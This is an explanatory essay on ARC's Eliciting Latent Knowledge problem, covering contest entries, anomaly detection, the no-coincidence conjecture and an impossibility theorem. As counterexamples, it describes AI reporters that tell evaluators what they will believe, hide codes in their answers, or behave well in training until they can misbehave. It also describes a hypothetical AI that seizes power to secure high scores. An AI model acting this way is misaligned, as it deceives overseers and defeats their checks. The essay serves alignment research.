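ARC encouraged "dumb questions", and some of them exposed gaps in the wording. The announcement said that all the counterexamples involved a mismatch between the predictor's concepts and human ones. One reader took this to mean that the AI might have no concept of a diamond being in the room. The reply was that ARC always assumes the AI could translate its picture into human terms quite easily, given the right incentive, but worries that training rewards something else. ARC originally planned to judge entries until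 about the end of January but might have stopped sooner, and another reader said this made him hesitant to invest the time. The final version of the announcement gave a deadline of 15 February.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reported on the first 30 proposals, from 25 people. ARC awarded $70,000 for them, including $20,000 to Sam Marks. Holden Karnofsky would have received $15,000 but was ineligible because he sat on ARC's board. According to ARC, the contest ended with 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, and no $50,000 award.

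Marks wanted to penalize reporters whose answers change sharply when the world changes only slightly. Suppose a thief repeatedly tries to put a screen in front of the camera, taking one second on the first attempt and half as long on each attempt as on the one before. The ninth attempt takes about 0.004 seconds, just long enough for the camera to record the movement. The tenth takes about 0.002 seconds, which is too short. The two attempts are almost the same, so a direct translator describes them in almost the same way. A human simulator reports a theft on the ninth attempt and a safe diamond on the tenth.

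To use this difference, developers need to measure how much the world has changed, and the obvious measure is how much the predictor's internal state has changed. The breaker describes a predictor that stores its beliefs as sentences. Inserting "not" into a sentence hardly alters the predictor's state but reverses the sentence's meaning, so an honest reporter's answers would also change sharply.

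The most popular approach was to train a reporter whose answers help another AI, for example to guess the predictor's internal state. Random or invented answers should be less useful than true ones. But the reporter could hide a code in its choice of words, and ARC gave only honorable mentions to entries that failed against this strategy. The better entries restricted the possible answers or checked them for consistency. To defeat these, the breaker needed a reporter that hid its code in answers about things people could not check, such as what was happening on the far side of the moon. Contestants could exclude irrelevant questions, so the breaker had to assume that tampering always leaves many relevant facts that the video doesn't settle. ARC considered this a substantial extra assumption about the world, so these entries won prizes.

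Several people proposed training a series of reporters for gradually improving predictors. The first predictor would be so simple that honest translation was the easiest way to answer, and each later reporter would need only a small update. Many machine learning researchers hold a similar view, that a system trained to be honest early will stay honest. The breaker describes a predictor that acquires a second, very different model of the world. The predictor might at first give the new model only 1% of the weight in its forecasts, but an honest reporter would immediately need a complete translator for it. If that translator took 300 bits and a human simulator took 200, training would favour the simulator for the new part.

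ARC answered other groups of entries in the same way:

| Proposal | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's internal state | The reporter treats that state as a source of random numbers and picks any story that fits the video |
| Penalize reporters that would help another model predict people | The human simulator scrambles its own workings so that no other model can easily reuse them |
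| Let the reporter see only a few of the predictor's internal values | Fewer values may be enough to tell what people will believe than to tell what is true |
| Compress the predictor's state until it no longer reveals what people will believe | The most efficient compression may work by simulating a person |
| Alter the predictor so that one answer changes, then check that the other answers still make sense | The reporter detects the alteration and simulates a person reasoning about that hypothetical case |
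| Let the predictor pass some of its work to a model that reasons as people do | The predictor describes an invented scene that makes the other model do useful calculations |

The Alignment Research Center could sort about 90% of the entries into such groups. Most explored approaches that the center had also considered, though several contained ideas or counterexamples that were new to it. The center admitted that it had underestimated how much the entries would converge. This convergence is good evidence that the statement conveyed the problem, since people working separately are unlikely to reach the same ideas from a confused description. But the contest did not test the text alone, because some of the successful entrants already knew the work well. Christiano and his co-authors had thanked Karnofsky and Carl Shulman in the report, and Beth Barnes had worked with Christiano on imitative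 generalization.

The judging also showed that the rules were unclear about what counted as a new counterexample. Some entries limited how much of the predictor a reporter could read. The counterexample to them had the same structure as one in the report but was not technically the same, and ARC was unsure whether it counted as new. The decision was easier for most of these entries because they included other elements that needed a more complex counterexample. ARC also acknowledged that its standards were slightly inconsistent between the two halves of the contest and that it made many "fuzzy judgment calls".

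The contest did not change the problem statement. After the results, a reader asked how ARC now saw ELK. The reply put the chance of a worst-case solution at perhaps one in three, and said that about nine months of work had mostly ruled out a simple trick but had not revealed a fundamental obstacle.

### An entry that lost the problem

One pseudonymous contestant, who had no experience in AI safety, received a few short comments from ARC but no response to the main analysis. The contestant then published the entry and asked other readers whether it was "not even wrong".

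The entry reduced the vault to three values, each true or false. The Observable was true if a diamond, real or fake, was visible. The Secret was true if the diamond was fake. An AI with unknown workings read both and wrote the Answer, and the training data could contain only what a person could see. The contestant pointed out that any training example rewarding "no" when a diamond was visible would apply equally to real and fake diamonds. If all combinations were equally likely, training could not produce the desired answers without breaking one of the problem's central assumptions.

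A reader replied that the entry had simplified the problem so much that it became unsolvable. In the original problem, people can check simple events but not complicated ones, so a method might learn from the simple events and extend to the rest. The entry had only two true-or-false values, so a method had nothing to extend to. Another reader objected to the assumption about equal likelihoods, because ELK requires a method that works even in the worst case. The contestant answered that the reduction was meant to show that any progress required relaxing an assumption, but agreed that the entry had gone wrong in places and tried to work out how its meaning had been lost.

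The reduction also removed the forecasting task. An AI that only reads a secret and writes an answer has no original loss to keep low, so the first two success conditions no longer apply. The main reason for saying that the AI knows the secret no longer applies either. Still, the contestant was right that labels based on what people see cannot distinguish the two reporters, and ARC's advice to look inside the model starts from much the same observation.

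The misreading was partly due to the formal statement. The contestant had read the whole report and believed they had understood it, but after so many examples could no longer tell which assumptions were allowed. The report seemed to forbid assumptions about how the AI worked and then assumed a Bayes net throughout. The formal statement was too brief to clear up details such as whether the loss could include randomness, or whether people could inspect the AI's state without altering it. Someone used to the builder-breaker game would know that a Bayes net is one test case among many, but the formal statement mentions a builder and a breaker only in passing, without explaining the game.

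### Whether a solution would prove too much

In February 2022, a group of readers responded to ARC's request for feedback with a more basic worry. They suspected that nobody could solve ontology identification, because a solution would produce knowledge that its training data could not contain.

They considered a method that trains a reporter to answer yes-or-no questions from a limited set of easy, correctly labelled cases. The method had to guarantee that the reporter never says "yes" when the true answer is "no", and that it correctly says "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set. ELK seems to need something like both guarantees, since an owner has to rely on the reporter in cases that people can't label.

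Suppose engineers label 500 bridges, and the reporter classifies another bridge as sound. The first guarantee makes this answer reliable, so the engineers add it to the data and run the method again on 501 cases. If both guarantees hold every time, and the predictor always computes something close enough to what the next reporter needs, the engineers can start from this small set of labels and repeat the process until the reporter answers every case correctly.

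The group found this suspicious because some answers seem to depend on what people value. One of them gave the example of an operation that turns a dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog looks healthy, but it will starve because its body can't use any food on Earth. A mirror-image diamond, by contrast, is as good as the original. To apply "in the vault" to the mirrored diamond but not "healthy" to the mirrored dog, the reporter apparently needs information about what people want from diamonds and dogs, which nobody put into the labels. The group had found no formal contradiction and described the work as a search for an impossibility proof.

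One reader replied that the argument begins with cases that have an objective answer, but its surprising conclusion concerns cases where the meaning of the question has become unclear. The guarantees also have to hold for every possible easy set, so including more kinds of case makes them harder to believe. Another reader suggested that the reporter could answer "ambiguous", and the AI could choose only plans for which the answer was a plain "yes". Others thought the process might stop at some natural boundary before it reached every case.

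The group answered that a critic had to give up one of three things: a true answer in every case, the ability to extend to at least one more case, or the guarantee against a false "yes". They thought it was hard to give up any of them without abandoning the project.

The argument fails as an objection to ARC's statement. The third success condition covers only answers that the model unambiguously knows to be worse, so a solution does not have to handle cases where the question has lost its meaning. A reporter that handled every clear case would be extremely useful and would not need to contain a theory of human values.

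The dog is still a difficult example, because an owner who has never heard of mirror-image molecules would not realize her question had become unclear. Christiano and colleagues would have her ask why the dog looks healthy, and the answer "it recovered from an ordinary operation" would be plainly false. She could also ask whether it can digest its dinner. Both questions fall within narrow elicitation, but she has to think to ask them.

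## Later restatements, from anomaly detection to an impossibility theorem

By late 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) was working almost entirely on the idea from the ELK report that had most excited it, asking why a reporter's answers are consistent. In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which ARC published on 25 November 2022, Christiano described the version of the problem that he and Mark Xu had developed from this idea.

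### The usual reason

In this version, the vault's owner tries to explain the predictor's forecasts instead of asking the AI questions. She collects data from many nights when the predictor forecasts that the cameras will show a diamond and the diamond really is there. She then looks for an explanation of why the predictor forecasts such a specific pattern, in which millions of pixels form a diamond, several cameras agree, and the diamond looks the same from one minute to the next. If the predictor simulates physics, the explanation might be that light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. On a new night, she checks whether the same explanation accounts for the forecast.

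Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames. The forecast still shows a diamond, but only because he copied its appearance. Even an atom-for-atom replica would fail the check. A diamond's atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances can't dislodge them, whereas the swap is a huge disturbance that happens to leave the same arrangement of atoms.

Christiano writes f for the predictor combined with some property of its output, such as whether the diamond looks safe. Over a training set D, f varies around its average, E[f]. Given a new input x*, the task is to work out how much of

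f(x*) − E[f]

comes from the mechanisms that explain the variation on D. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for strange inputs. This method looks for inputs that the model handles in a strange way, even if they look perfectly normal.

The new version keeps the vault and the worst-case standard but drops the reporter, the questions in ordinary language and the human model of the world. A human simulator can no longer arise in the old way, because nobody trains anything to match human answers. The new version also avoids the undefined word "knows", but it needs a definition of "explanation", and the Alignment Research Center admitted that it did not have an adequate one.

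### Good reasons that look like bad ones

A real predictor might forecast a safe-looking diamond for many different reasons, and the owner can't tell which involve tampering. ARC suggested that she choose a small number ε, larger than the share of her training cases that could involve tampering. Any set of reasons that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the safe-looking forecasts might be the complete set of good ones. She trusts a new forecast only if every such set explains it.

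With ε at 1% and invented figures, the method works as follows:

| Reason the diamond looks safe | Share of training cases | Can a set reach 99% without it? | New case with this reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tried to steal it | 90.0% | No | Trusted |
| The lock stopped a thief | 9.2% | No | Trusted |
| A dog frightened a thief away | 0.3% | Yes | Flagged |
| Someone tampered with the camera | 0.5% | Yes | Flagged |

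The dog is a false alarm, a kind of error ARC considered mild because the owner can make ε smaller or ask for plans that more closely resemble the training cases.

ARC took a related problem more seriously. If nobody attempted a robbery during training, the AI's first clever defence against a robber is also a new reason for the diamond to look safe, and the method may flag it just as it would flag tampering. ELK has to work in new situations, so the owner can't reject them all. ARC's tentative answer was to use two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. On an ordinary night or after a successful defence, both sensors give normal readings because the diamond is safe, whereas a robber who fakes both readings affects each sensor separately. ARC put this idea aside until it had a better account of explanations.

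The same check might catch a model that behaves well in training because it is waiting for a chance to misbehave. The model would use the same knowledge to behave well in training and to misbehave later, but ARC hoped the two behaviours would have different explanations.

### Presuming independence

Nobody expects to prove that a trained network's parameters make diamonds stay put. ARC therefore wanted a weaker kind of argument, which a later argument could overturn, and tried to formalize it in its 2022 paper on the presumption of independence. The basic rule is to treat quantities as unrelated until someone points out why they are related.

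The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) gives an example from number theory. Each whole number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score of all the numbers up to 2³⁰ (about a billion).

Suppose someone checks 1,000 of them and finds 520 even and 480 odd, for a total of +40. A pollster would divide by 1,000 and estimate the average at 0.04, assuming that the unchecked numbers resemble the checked ones. Under the presumption of independence, the 1,000 results provide no evidence about the other numbers, each of which is as likely to score −1 as +1. The estimate is then 40 / 2³⁰, or about 0.00000004.

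That estimate could be badly wrong if the scores are related. Mathematicians have not proved that the scores are unrelated, although this would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. ARC claims that if the presumption fails, it fails for a reason, which somebody could supply as advice to correct the estimate.

The pollster's assumption that a sample represents the whole is dangerous when the AI being studied might behave differently once testing ends. To trust a reporter, the vault's owner would need to know what produces its honest answers.

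### The no-coincidence conjecture

This plan requires surprising behaviour to have an explanation. The mathematician Timothy Gowers had proposed that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s, mathematicians would expect to find out why. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turned this principle into a conjecture that someone might prove or refute.

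The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which transform one string of 0s and 1s into another of the same length without ever sending two inputs to the same output. Let C be such a circuit on strings of length 3n:

C: {0,1}³ⁿ → {0,1}³ⁿ

Let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. If the circuit C behaved randomly, P(C) would hold only by an outrageous coincidence. If n is 10, there are 2²⁰ inputs that end in ten zeros, about a million, and each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that does too. About 1,024 of them should produce such an output, and the chance that none does is roughly e^(−1024). For general n, that chance is roughly e^(−2ⁿ).

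Some circuits do have the property. One that flips every digit turns final zeros into final ones, and anyone who looks at its wiring can see why P(C) holds. The conjecture states that there is always something of this kind to point at. More exactly, there is a checking procedure V, which runs in polynomial time (its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size), takes a circuit C and a string of advice π, and meets two conditions:

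1. For every C with property P, there is a π of polynomial length such that V(C, π) = 1.
2. For 99% of random reversible circuits, there is no such π.

The advice need not be a proof, because V may accept some circuits that lack the property, as long as it rejects nearly all random ones. If the second condition required V to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

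ARC reached this wording by finding flaws in earlier ones, much as it had done with training strategies. It first considered circuits with a single output digit and the property of always outputting 1. But many random circuits always output 1 anyway, and V could do well without advice by trying a few inputs.

The conjecture states the assumption behind anomaly detection precisely enough that it could be disproved. It leaves out the rest of the problem, including the diamond, the human and training. ARC says it may lose faith that neural networks are explainable and change direction if the conjecture is false for an interesting reason. A note on the forum version of *A computational no-coincidence principle* calls belief in the conjecture "at least partly load-bearing" for the whole agenda, though ARC formulated it in 2023 and had not worked on it directly for some time.

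Other researchers have also worked on the computational no-coincidence conjecture. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) proves that, given a plausible extra assumption, a weak version of the conjecture implies much stronger ones. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) show that very wide networks with random parameters have nearly independent outputs exactly when the function each unit applies is nonlinear and averages zero over normally distributed inputs. Such networks could replace the random circuits in the conjecture, bringing it closer to machine learning. Neither result shows that the conjecture is true, and some researchers who discussed it with ARC don't share the intuition behind it.

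### ARC's agenda in 2026

ARC's recent work aims to use explanations differently, to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe even if it never does so in testing, and then to train the model to lower that estimate. The guiding conjecture, called the matching sampling principle, is that for any network design, some procedure can estimate a network's average behaviour from its parameters at least as well as running the network on random inputs, when both are judged across random networks of that design. ARC has a procedure that often beats sampling for simple networks with random parameters, and has opened a public contest to improve on it. Progress here is easier to measure than in the ELK contest, where the judges had to decide whether a counterexample was new.

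Anomaly detection, the part closest to ELK, has become optional. In the 2026 overview, an Alignment Research Center researcher, speaking only for himself, says it is "mostly on the back burner". He adds that nobody has turned the hope into a well-defined conjecture and that he can't begin to say how it would work.

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, published a detailed criticism of its agenda after he left, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025). ARC supported him in writing it, and ARC's *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* recommends it. Matolcsi argues that some things a model has learned have no deeper explanation, such as the fact that "Obama" often follows "Barack" in text. But he sees no principled line between accepting facts like this without explanation and accepting "the model behaves nicely when asked", which could conceal deception.

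In a 2026 reply, someone who had returned to ARC, evidently Christiano, accepted that this was a serious problem for the earlier plan. ARC had then expected to treat some logical facts, such as the value of a queen in chess, as brute regularities. It now intends to explain everything a network computes and to take only facts about the outside data as given. Those facts should be as simple as possible, but "this model is always nice" is about as complicated as the model itself. The new plan distinguishes more clearly between what ARC must explain and what it can take as given, but it is also more ambitious, as the reply's author acknowledged. ARC has yet to explain a trained network of any interesting size in this way. Matolcsi responded that he was no longer close enough to the work to judge the update.

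Christiano describes the agenda in *Returning to ARC* (2026) as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, which he thinks is less than 50% likely.

### Vaults that researchers can build

Christiano recommended that experimenters work on anomaly detection, partly because they could already study hard versions of it in existing models, which was not yet true of ELK. He suggested, for example, training a network to misbehave on inputs with a hidden trigger and then detecting those inputs as they arrive.

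The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also sketched a SmartVault small enough to run on a computer. A diamond sits on a pressure plate in a grid of walls and movable rocks, and two cameras each report the colour of whatever is in front of them. A robot can rearrange the grid for 200 steps before a robber wakes up and tries to push the diamond off the edge. Researchers train a model to predict the sensor readings, then try to distinguish plans that protect the diamond from plans that put diamond-coloured rocks in front of the cameras. ARC expected simple training to solve this, because in such a small world there is little reason for a human simulator to be easier to learn than a direct translator. Solving it by anomaly detection would be harder, but ARC hoped that approach would be more likely to work on larger problems.

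In 2023, Fabien Roger and colleagues built a benchmark of this kind for language models, called *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. It has four collections of texts, and each text comes with several measurements of whether some event occurred. When all the measurements are positive, the task is to determine whether the event really happened or something interfered with the measurements. Their techniques beat simple baselines on most of the collections but left room for improvement. Friedl and colleagues want more benchmarks like it for testing proposed solutions to ELK.

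EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, used a different design, described in its *MAD research update*. It trained "quirky" language models to answer accurately when a prompt began with "Alice:" and to follow a fixed but unreliable rule when it began with "Bob:". Bob's rule often gives the right answer, so a detector has to use the model's internal activity, not just its answers, to tell when the model has switched to that rule. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* tested many detectors on such models. They separated the two cases very well on some tasks, but no detector did so reliably.

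These experiments give researchers a correct answer to score against, which the original vault problem lacks, because the researchers trained the second way of answering into the model themselves. A detector that identifies Bob's answers has found a deliberately trained difference between two mechanisms, and may not find one that arose unnoticed.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (August 2026) returns to training on answers and presents its method as a way to elicit latent knowledge. During training, developers vary how good the evaluation is and tell the model which standard applies. When they use the model, they ask it to answer for an ideal evaluator. In the bridge example, some training answers would come from engineers with photographs and others from engineers who had opened up the girder. The adviser would then answer as if for an engineer who could see everything. The method works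 only if the model extends the pattern beyond the best evaluator in its training. The breaker of 2021 would reply that the model might learn to treat "ideal" as meaning the best human evaluation available.

### A weather reporter

Friedl and colleagues wanted to know whether any method that trains on answers could rule out that reply. They needed definitions that covered all such methods, and built them from causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with added nodes for decisions and for the reward that training is meant to maximize.

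Their example is an AI that reads weather reports and answers questions about them. The reports give the temperature, rainfall and wind speed, but not sunshine. Sunshine affects all three, so the AI can make an informed guess about it. The developers have the same reports and no record of sunshine, so they cannot base the reward directly on it.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
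| Y | The latent variable in question | Whether the sun was shining |
| D | The AI's answer | "Sunny" |
| E | The evaluator's best guess about Y | What the developers conclude from the report |
| M* | The true causal model of the world | How sunshine really affects the readings |
| Mᴬ | The AI's own model of the world | How the AI thinks sunshine affects them |
| S | The conditions available in training | Reports with temperatures around 10°C |
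| σ | One set of conditions, in training or outside it | Reports from a hotter country, around 20°C |

They define an agent as a function that takes any conditions σ and returns a policy, which is a rule for answering. An agent is robustly capable if its policy earns the highest possible expected reward under all conditions. Suppose the wind gauge jams and shows "no wind" every day. If the reward depends on the real wind, a robustly capable agent that learns of the fault stops repeating the reading and infers the wind from everything else.

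An answer y is honest if no other value ŷ is more probable in the agent's own model, given what it has observed:

Pr(Y = y | observations) ≥ Pr(Y = ŷ | observations), calculated in Mᴬ

If the AI assigns a 60% chance to sun, 20% to rain and 20% to fog, its honest answer is "sunny", even if the day turns out foggy. A solution to ELK is then a training strategy that produces an honest, robustly capable agent that can answer questions.

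This definition keeps two of the three success conditions of 2021, performance and honesty, but drops the limit on computation. It also replaces the undefined "knows" with a comparison of probabilities, which is stricter. For example, an AI that thinks sun is 51% likely and fog 49% likely is dishonest if it says "foggy", which would not be a clear failure under the 2021 statement.

### When rewarding truth is enough

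Developers can't reward honesty directly, because they can't see the AI's beliefs. They might reward true answers instead. Friedl and colleagues explain the difference between honesty and truthfulness with a football referee who relies on assistants to judge whether a player is offside. If his assistants are right 99% of the time and he repeats one of their mistakes, he is honest but not truthful. Another referee has perfect assistants but wrongly believes they were bribed. If he overrules one of their correct calls, he is also honest but not truthful.

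The first referee lacked information and the second had a bad model of the world. The paper proves that when an agent has neither problem, its honest and truthful answers are the same. If an agent's observations determine the true answer and the agent is capable enough, its best guesses are always right. The proof uses an earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, who also worked on this paper. That theorem shows that an agent can perform well under every change of conditions only if it has learned the true causal structure of its environment.

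The condition about information is so demanding that assistants who are right 99% of the time don't meet it. But rewarding truth encourages honesty even when the condition isn't met, since an agent that isn't sure of the answer maximizes its expected reward by giving the one it thinks most probable. The remaining difficulty is that whoever gives the reward has to know the truth.

### The impossibility result

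In practice an evaluator gives the reward, and the AI earns it by matching the evaluator's best guess. Friedl and colleagues call an agent that always does this an evaluation simulator. It is a more general version of the human simulator, since the evaluator might also be a machine.

The first result concerns evaluators who make predictable mistakes in training. Suppose the developers take every warm, dry report to mean sunshine, but at one coastal station warm, dry days with an east wind are usually foggy. On such a day, the AI's best guess is that the weather is foggy but the developers will judge it sunny. Saying "sunny" earns more reward, so every robustly capable agent says it.

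Christiano and colleagues had allowed for a few errors in the labels. The impossibility theorem needs only a single predictable kind of mistake, because its definition of capability requires the best possible reward and excludes any other influence on training.

The main theorem supposes that the evaluator makes no mistakes at all in training, but would make one somewhere outside it. The proof compares two rewards:

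- **U** pays 1 if the answer is the most probable value of Y given what the AI has observed, and 0 otherwise.
- **Ũ** pays 1 if D = E, so that the answer matches the evaluator's, and 0 otherwise.

It then takes four steps:

1. Under every condition in S, the evaluator is right, so the same policies are best for U and for Ũ.
2. Consider an agent that pursues Ũ perfectly under all conditions. By step 1, it is also perfect by the standard of U throughout training.
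3. Outside S there is a condition where the evaluator is wrong. There the agent gives the evaluator's answer, which is not the most probable one.
4. If the training strategy might produce any agent that does perfectly in training, it might produce this one.

For the weather reporter, the condition in step 3 could be a new heating vent beside the thermometer. The developers see a warm reading and think the day was sunny. The AI can infer from the other readings that it was overcast, but the evaluation simulator outputs "sunny".

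### How much the theorem rules out

In their abstract, Friedl and colleagues state the result for every feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour. The theorem itself covers only strategies that are "indifferent" between robustly capable agents, meaning that, for all the developers know, training might produce any of them. For example, training on correct answers alone depends only on behaviour, but the theorem would not apply to it if someone showed that gradient descent always finds the honest agent because that agent is simpler.

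Most of the conclusion follows directly from assuming that the strategy is indifferent. The proof adds that the evaluation simulator is among the agents that perform perfectly in training. Christiano and colleagues had already observed in 2021 that the human simulator and the direct translator earn the same loss on correctly labelled data. The 2026 version gives the exact conditions for the tie and extends it to any evaluator and any reward based on that evaluator's judgment. It doesn't establish how likely the bad outcome is, since even a strategy that produced an evaluation simulator once in a million attempts would not be certain to avoid one.

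For Christiano and colleagues in 2021, the hard part of the work began with the tie, and they responded with penalties on a reporter's size, its computation time and the parts of the predictor it reads. The theorem does not address these penalties because it describes an agent only by the policies it returns. Two agents that always give the same answers count as the same agent, however differently they compute them. The result therefore covers the first half of the ELK report, on better training data, and leaves the second half open.

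The formal version also assumes that the AI and its developers divide the world into the same variables, so that "sunshine" means the same thing to both. This leaves out the mismatch between human and AI concepts, which Christiano had formalized in June 2021 with separate models of the world for each. The omission does little harm to the negative result, which shows that training on answers can go wrong even when the AI's concepts don't need translating. It matters more for the definition of success, because Friedl and colleagues leave to future work what it would mean for an AI to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in its model of the world. They also consider only questions about the value of a variable, and they assume that the evaluator has a correct model of the world, an assumption they call overly optimistic.

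Economists have ways to make people reveal what they believe. In a sealed auction where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, each person does best by bidding what the object is worth to them. But the auctioneer must hand over the object, and the bidders already have their preferences. ELK instead requires training that shapes the AI's preferences so that it stays honest later, when nobody is rewarding it.

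The obvious way around the theorem is to look inside the model. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability tools to provide some of the feedback, and ARC's whole agenda depends on a model's internals. But most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a network's parameters were scrambled in this way, reading them would reveal no more than observing the network's behaviour. ARC plans to avoid this by watching the network throughout training and recording each new structure as it forms.

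### The forecasts of 2021

Christiano and colleagues hoped that by the end of 2022 they would either be much closer to solving ELK or know what made it difficult. They were not much closer, but by then the Alignment Research Center could name two core difficulties, defining an explanation and finding one automatically. This partly fulfilled the second hope, though these were difficulties for one approach to ELK and might not be what makes the problem hard in general.

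Christiano had given a 25% chance that major progress within a year would change the overall picture. ARC changed its approach in that year, but the new approach developed an idea from the original report and produced no algorithm, so it is hard to count as progress that major. This is no evidence of poor judgment, since he had considered such progress unlikely.

A later forecast was less accurate. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divides the plan for ELK into three steps: formalize explanations, find them, and check whether a particular case happened because of a given explanation. It predicted significant progress on the first and third steps within six months. The third step, anomaly detection, still had no well-defined conjecture by 2026.

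Whether ELK has a worst-case solution, earlier given a 50% chance, remains unsettled. Nobody has found one, and the impossibility theorem doesn't apply to the methods ARC considered most promising. Christiano now gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. That estimate has a deadline and covers more than ELK, so it can't be read as a revision of the 50%. In *Returning to ARC*, he adds that if the approach fails, there is a significant probability that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

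## Whether people must pose such problems before AI systems can work on them

What alignment researchers ought to finish before AI makes their labour obsolete depends on which parts of the work only people can do. Posing ELK involved at least five kinds of work:

| Kind of work | Example from ELK | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to care about | The owner must learn that the diamond is gone, but not how the thief got in | A say in what people will accept |
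| Generating counterexamples | A reporter that memorizes its predictor | Search, and knowledge of how training works |
| Judging a failure story plausible | Dropping the AI that simulates its own computer | Knowledge of what could happen, and a decision about when to stop asking for detail |
| Recognizing a clear case of "knowing" | An adviser that forecasts the vibrations of a cracked bridge and calls it sound | Agreement about how people use words |
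| Writing definitions | Honesty as giving the answer the agent thinks most probable | Mathematical skill, and a sense of what the definition has to cover |

### Human judgement or ordinary skill

Christiano and colleagues explain their choice of problem with a deliberately silly example. Suppose the best way to train a very intelligent AI is to have it bake cakes and score each one out of 10. Once this imaginary baker, Cakey, is clever enough, it stages a coup and forces everyone to give it tens for ever. The researchers want Cakey's knowledge without building Cakey. In their plan, people with AI assistants would search for instructions that let them bake equally good cakes. A solution to ELK would translate whatever picture of the world those instructions contained into human terms. People could then score possible futures, and developers could train a safer AI on the scores. After looking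 for weak points in this plan, the three researchers concluded that much of its difficulty lay in ELK.

That conclusion combines a preference with a technical judgement. The preference is common. The authors had met nobody who would trust an AI to build a factory in Tanzania if people couldn't find out whether the factory made drones designed to kill them. An AI system could predict this preference from ordinary human writing. People should still make the final decision, since their lives are at stake, but they can approve a goal that somebody else has drafted. The technical judgement that this question was the place to start was much rarer, even though many researchers worried about AI systems that hide things.

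Generating counterexamples is the closest of the five to pure skill, and some entrants to the prize contest found counterexamples that were new to ARC. Anyone who understands a training method can check whether a proposed bad reporter fits all the labels, so an AI system that produced a thousand candidates would be useful even if 990 failed.

Judging plausibility doesn't seem to require a specifically human ability either, because whether a network could learn a particular rule is a question of fact. But an AI system's judgments would be hard to grade. In the comments on *My research methodology*, Christiano says he treats a story as plausible until somebody proves it implausible. He calls this a low bar, though Shah doubted that he could apply it himself. Experts who can't agree on a rule for judging plausibility have no answer key for grading an AI system. Even if the system judged such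 stories better than any of them, they would struggle to distinguish it from one that was merely more confident.

Recognizing what an AI knows depends on what people mean by their words. In an example from Christiano and his co-authors, people think that bad air, or "miasma", causes flu, while their AI knows about viruses. If ten guests fell ill after a party, the researchers would like the AI to report miasma, because people use the word for a pattern that has a real cause. If someone had poisoned the guests, the match with that pattern would be a coincidence, and the AI should not blame miasma. Yet the researchers would never accept either case as a counterexample to a training method, because the human idea of miasma is too vague to support unambiguous statements. The idea of a diamond on a pedestal is clear enough to support them. People are the authority on which statements are unambiguous,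 since the language is theirs, though a system that had read enough of it could probably predict most of their verdicts.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" says a formal definition of the problem is unlikely before somebody solves it. If that is right, neither people nor AI systems could have supplied one in advance. Friedl and colleagues have since defined honesty with ordinary probability theory, and a capable AI system could surely have done the algebra. But they also had to decide what to leave out, and they left out the mismatch between human and AI concepts. Seeing how much that omission matters takes some knowledge of the problem's history.

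People are in a special position to say what they want and what they mean. They did the rest of the work of framing and refining the eliciting-latent-knowledge problem because no AI system in 2021 could do it. Giving that work to AI systems today would require some way to check the result.

### The case for people going first

Christiano and his co-authors argued that advance work would make delegation easier, partly in answer to optimists who expect to build only fairly weak AI systems and let those solve alignment. Suppose such a system can run a thousand experiments a day but cannot tell which failures matter. If researchers tell it to "make AI honest", it may use all thousand to train models to sound candid. If they also give it the ELK report, it can first test each idea against the human simulator, so the earlier work would make up for the system's lack of judgement.

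Joe Carlsmith, who wrote *Can we safely automate alignment research*, gives a fuller account of why judgement is hard to delegate. He is interested in AI systems that can safely do every intellectual task in alignment research as well as the best human experts. If people can tell good work from bad, they can train a system on their verdicts, or at least keep adjusting it until the work improves. He sorts research by how people tell:

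| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | Example in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number-go-up" | They check whether a score improved | Making a model flatter its users less often |
| Normal science | They run experiments or check proofs | Testing whether a model hides its goals during training |
| Conceptual research | They think about it and argue | Formalizing concepts, or describing a new threat |

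The categories depend on how work can be checked, regardless of how much insight it required. Einstein's theory of relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research, because physicists could check its mathematics and predictions. He thinks people have been fairly good at evaluating normal science but weak at evaluating work in fields such as philosophy, where experts disagree for centuries. Posing ELK falls into the same category as philosophy.

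People also judge work by where it came from. Carlsmith gives the example of a detective who believes Bob's alibi because Bob could hardly have invented so many consistent details. The same alibi from a superintelligent Bob would prove little. Readers of the ELK report had similar evidence about its authors, because they could look up the methods Christiano had proposed and abandoned and the drafts he had marked as superseded. If an AI system produced an equally fluent document in an afternoon, a reader would have to judge it by the text alone.

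Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, describe how automated alignment research could go wrong even if no AI system is trying to sabotage it. Alignment includes many fuzzy tasks that people find hard to supervise, and research on these tasks could look compelling to people and to other AI systems yet contain a systematic error that none of them notices. Developers would then be confident that a new system was safe when it was not. Bowkis and colleagues consider this worse in one respect than failing to find a solution, because people who fail openly at least know they don't have one.

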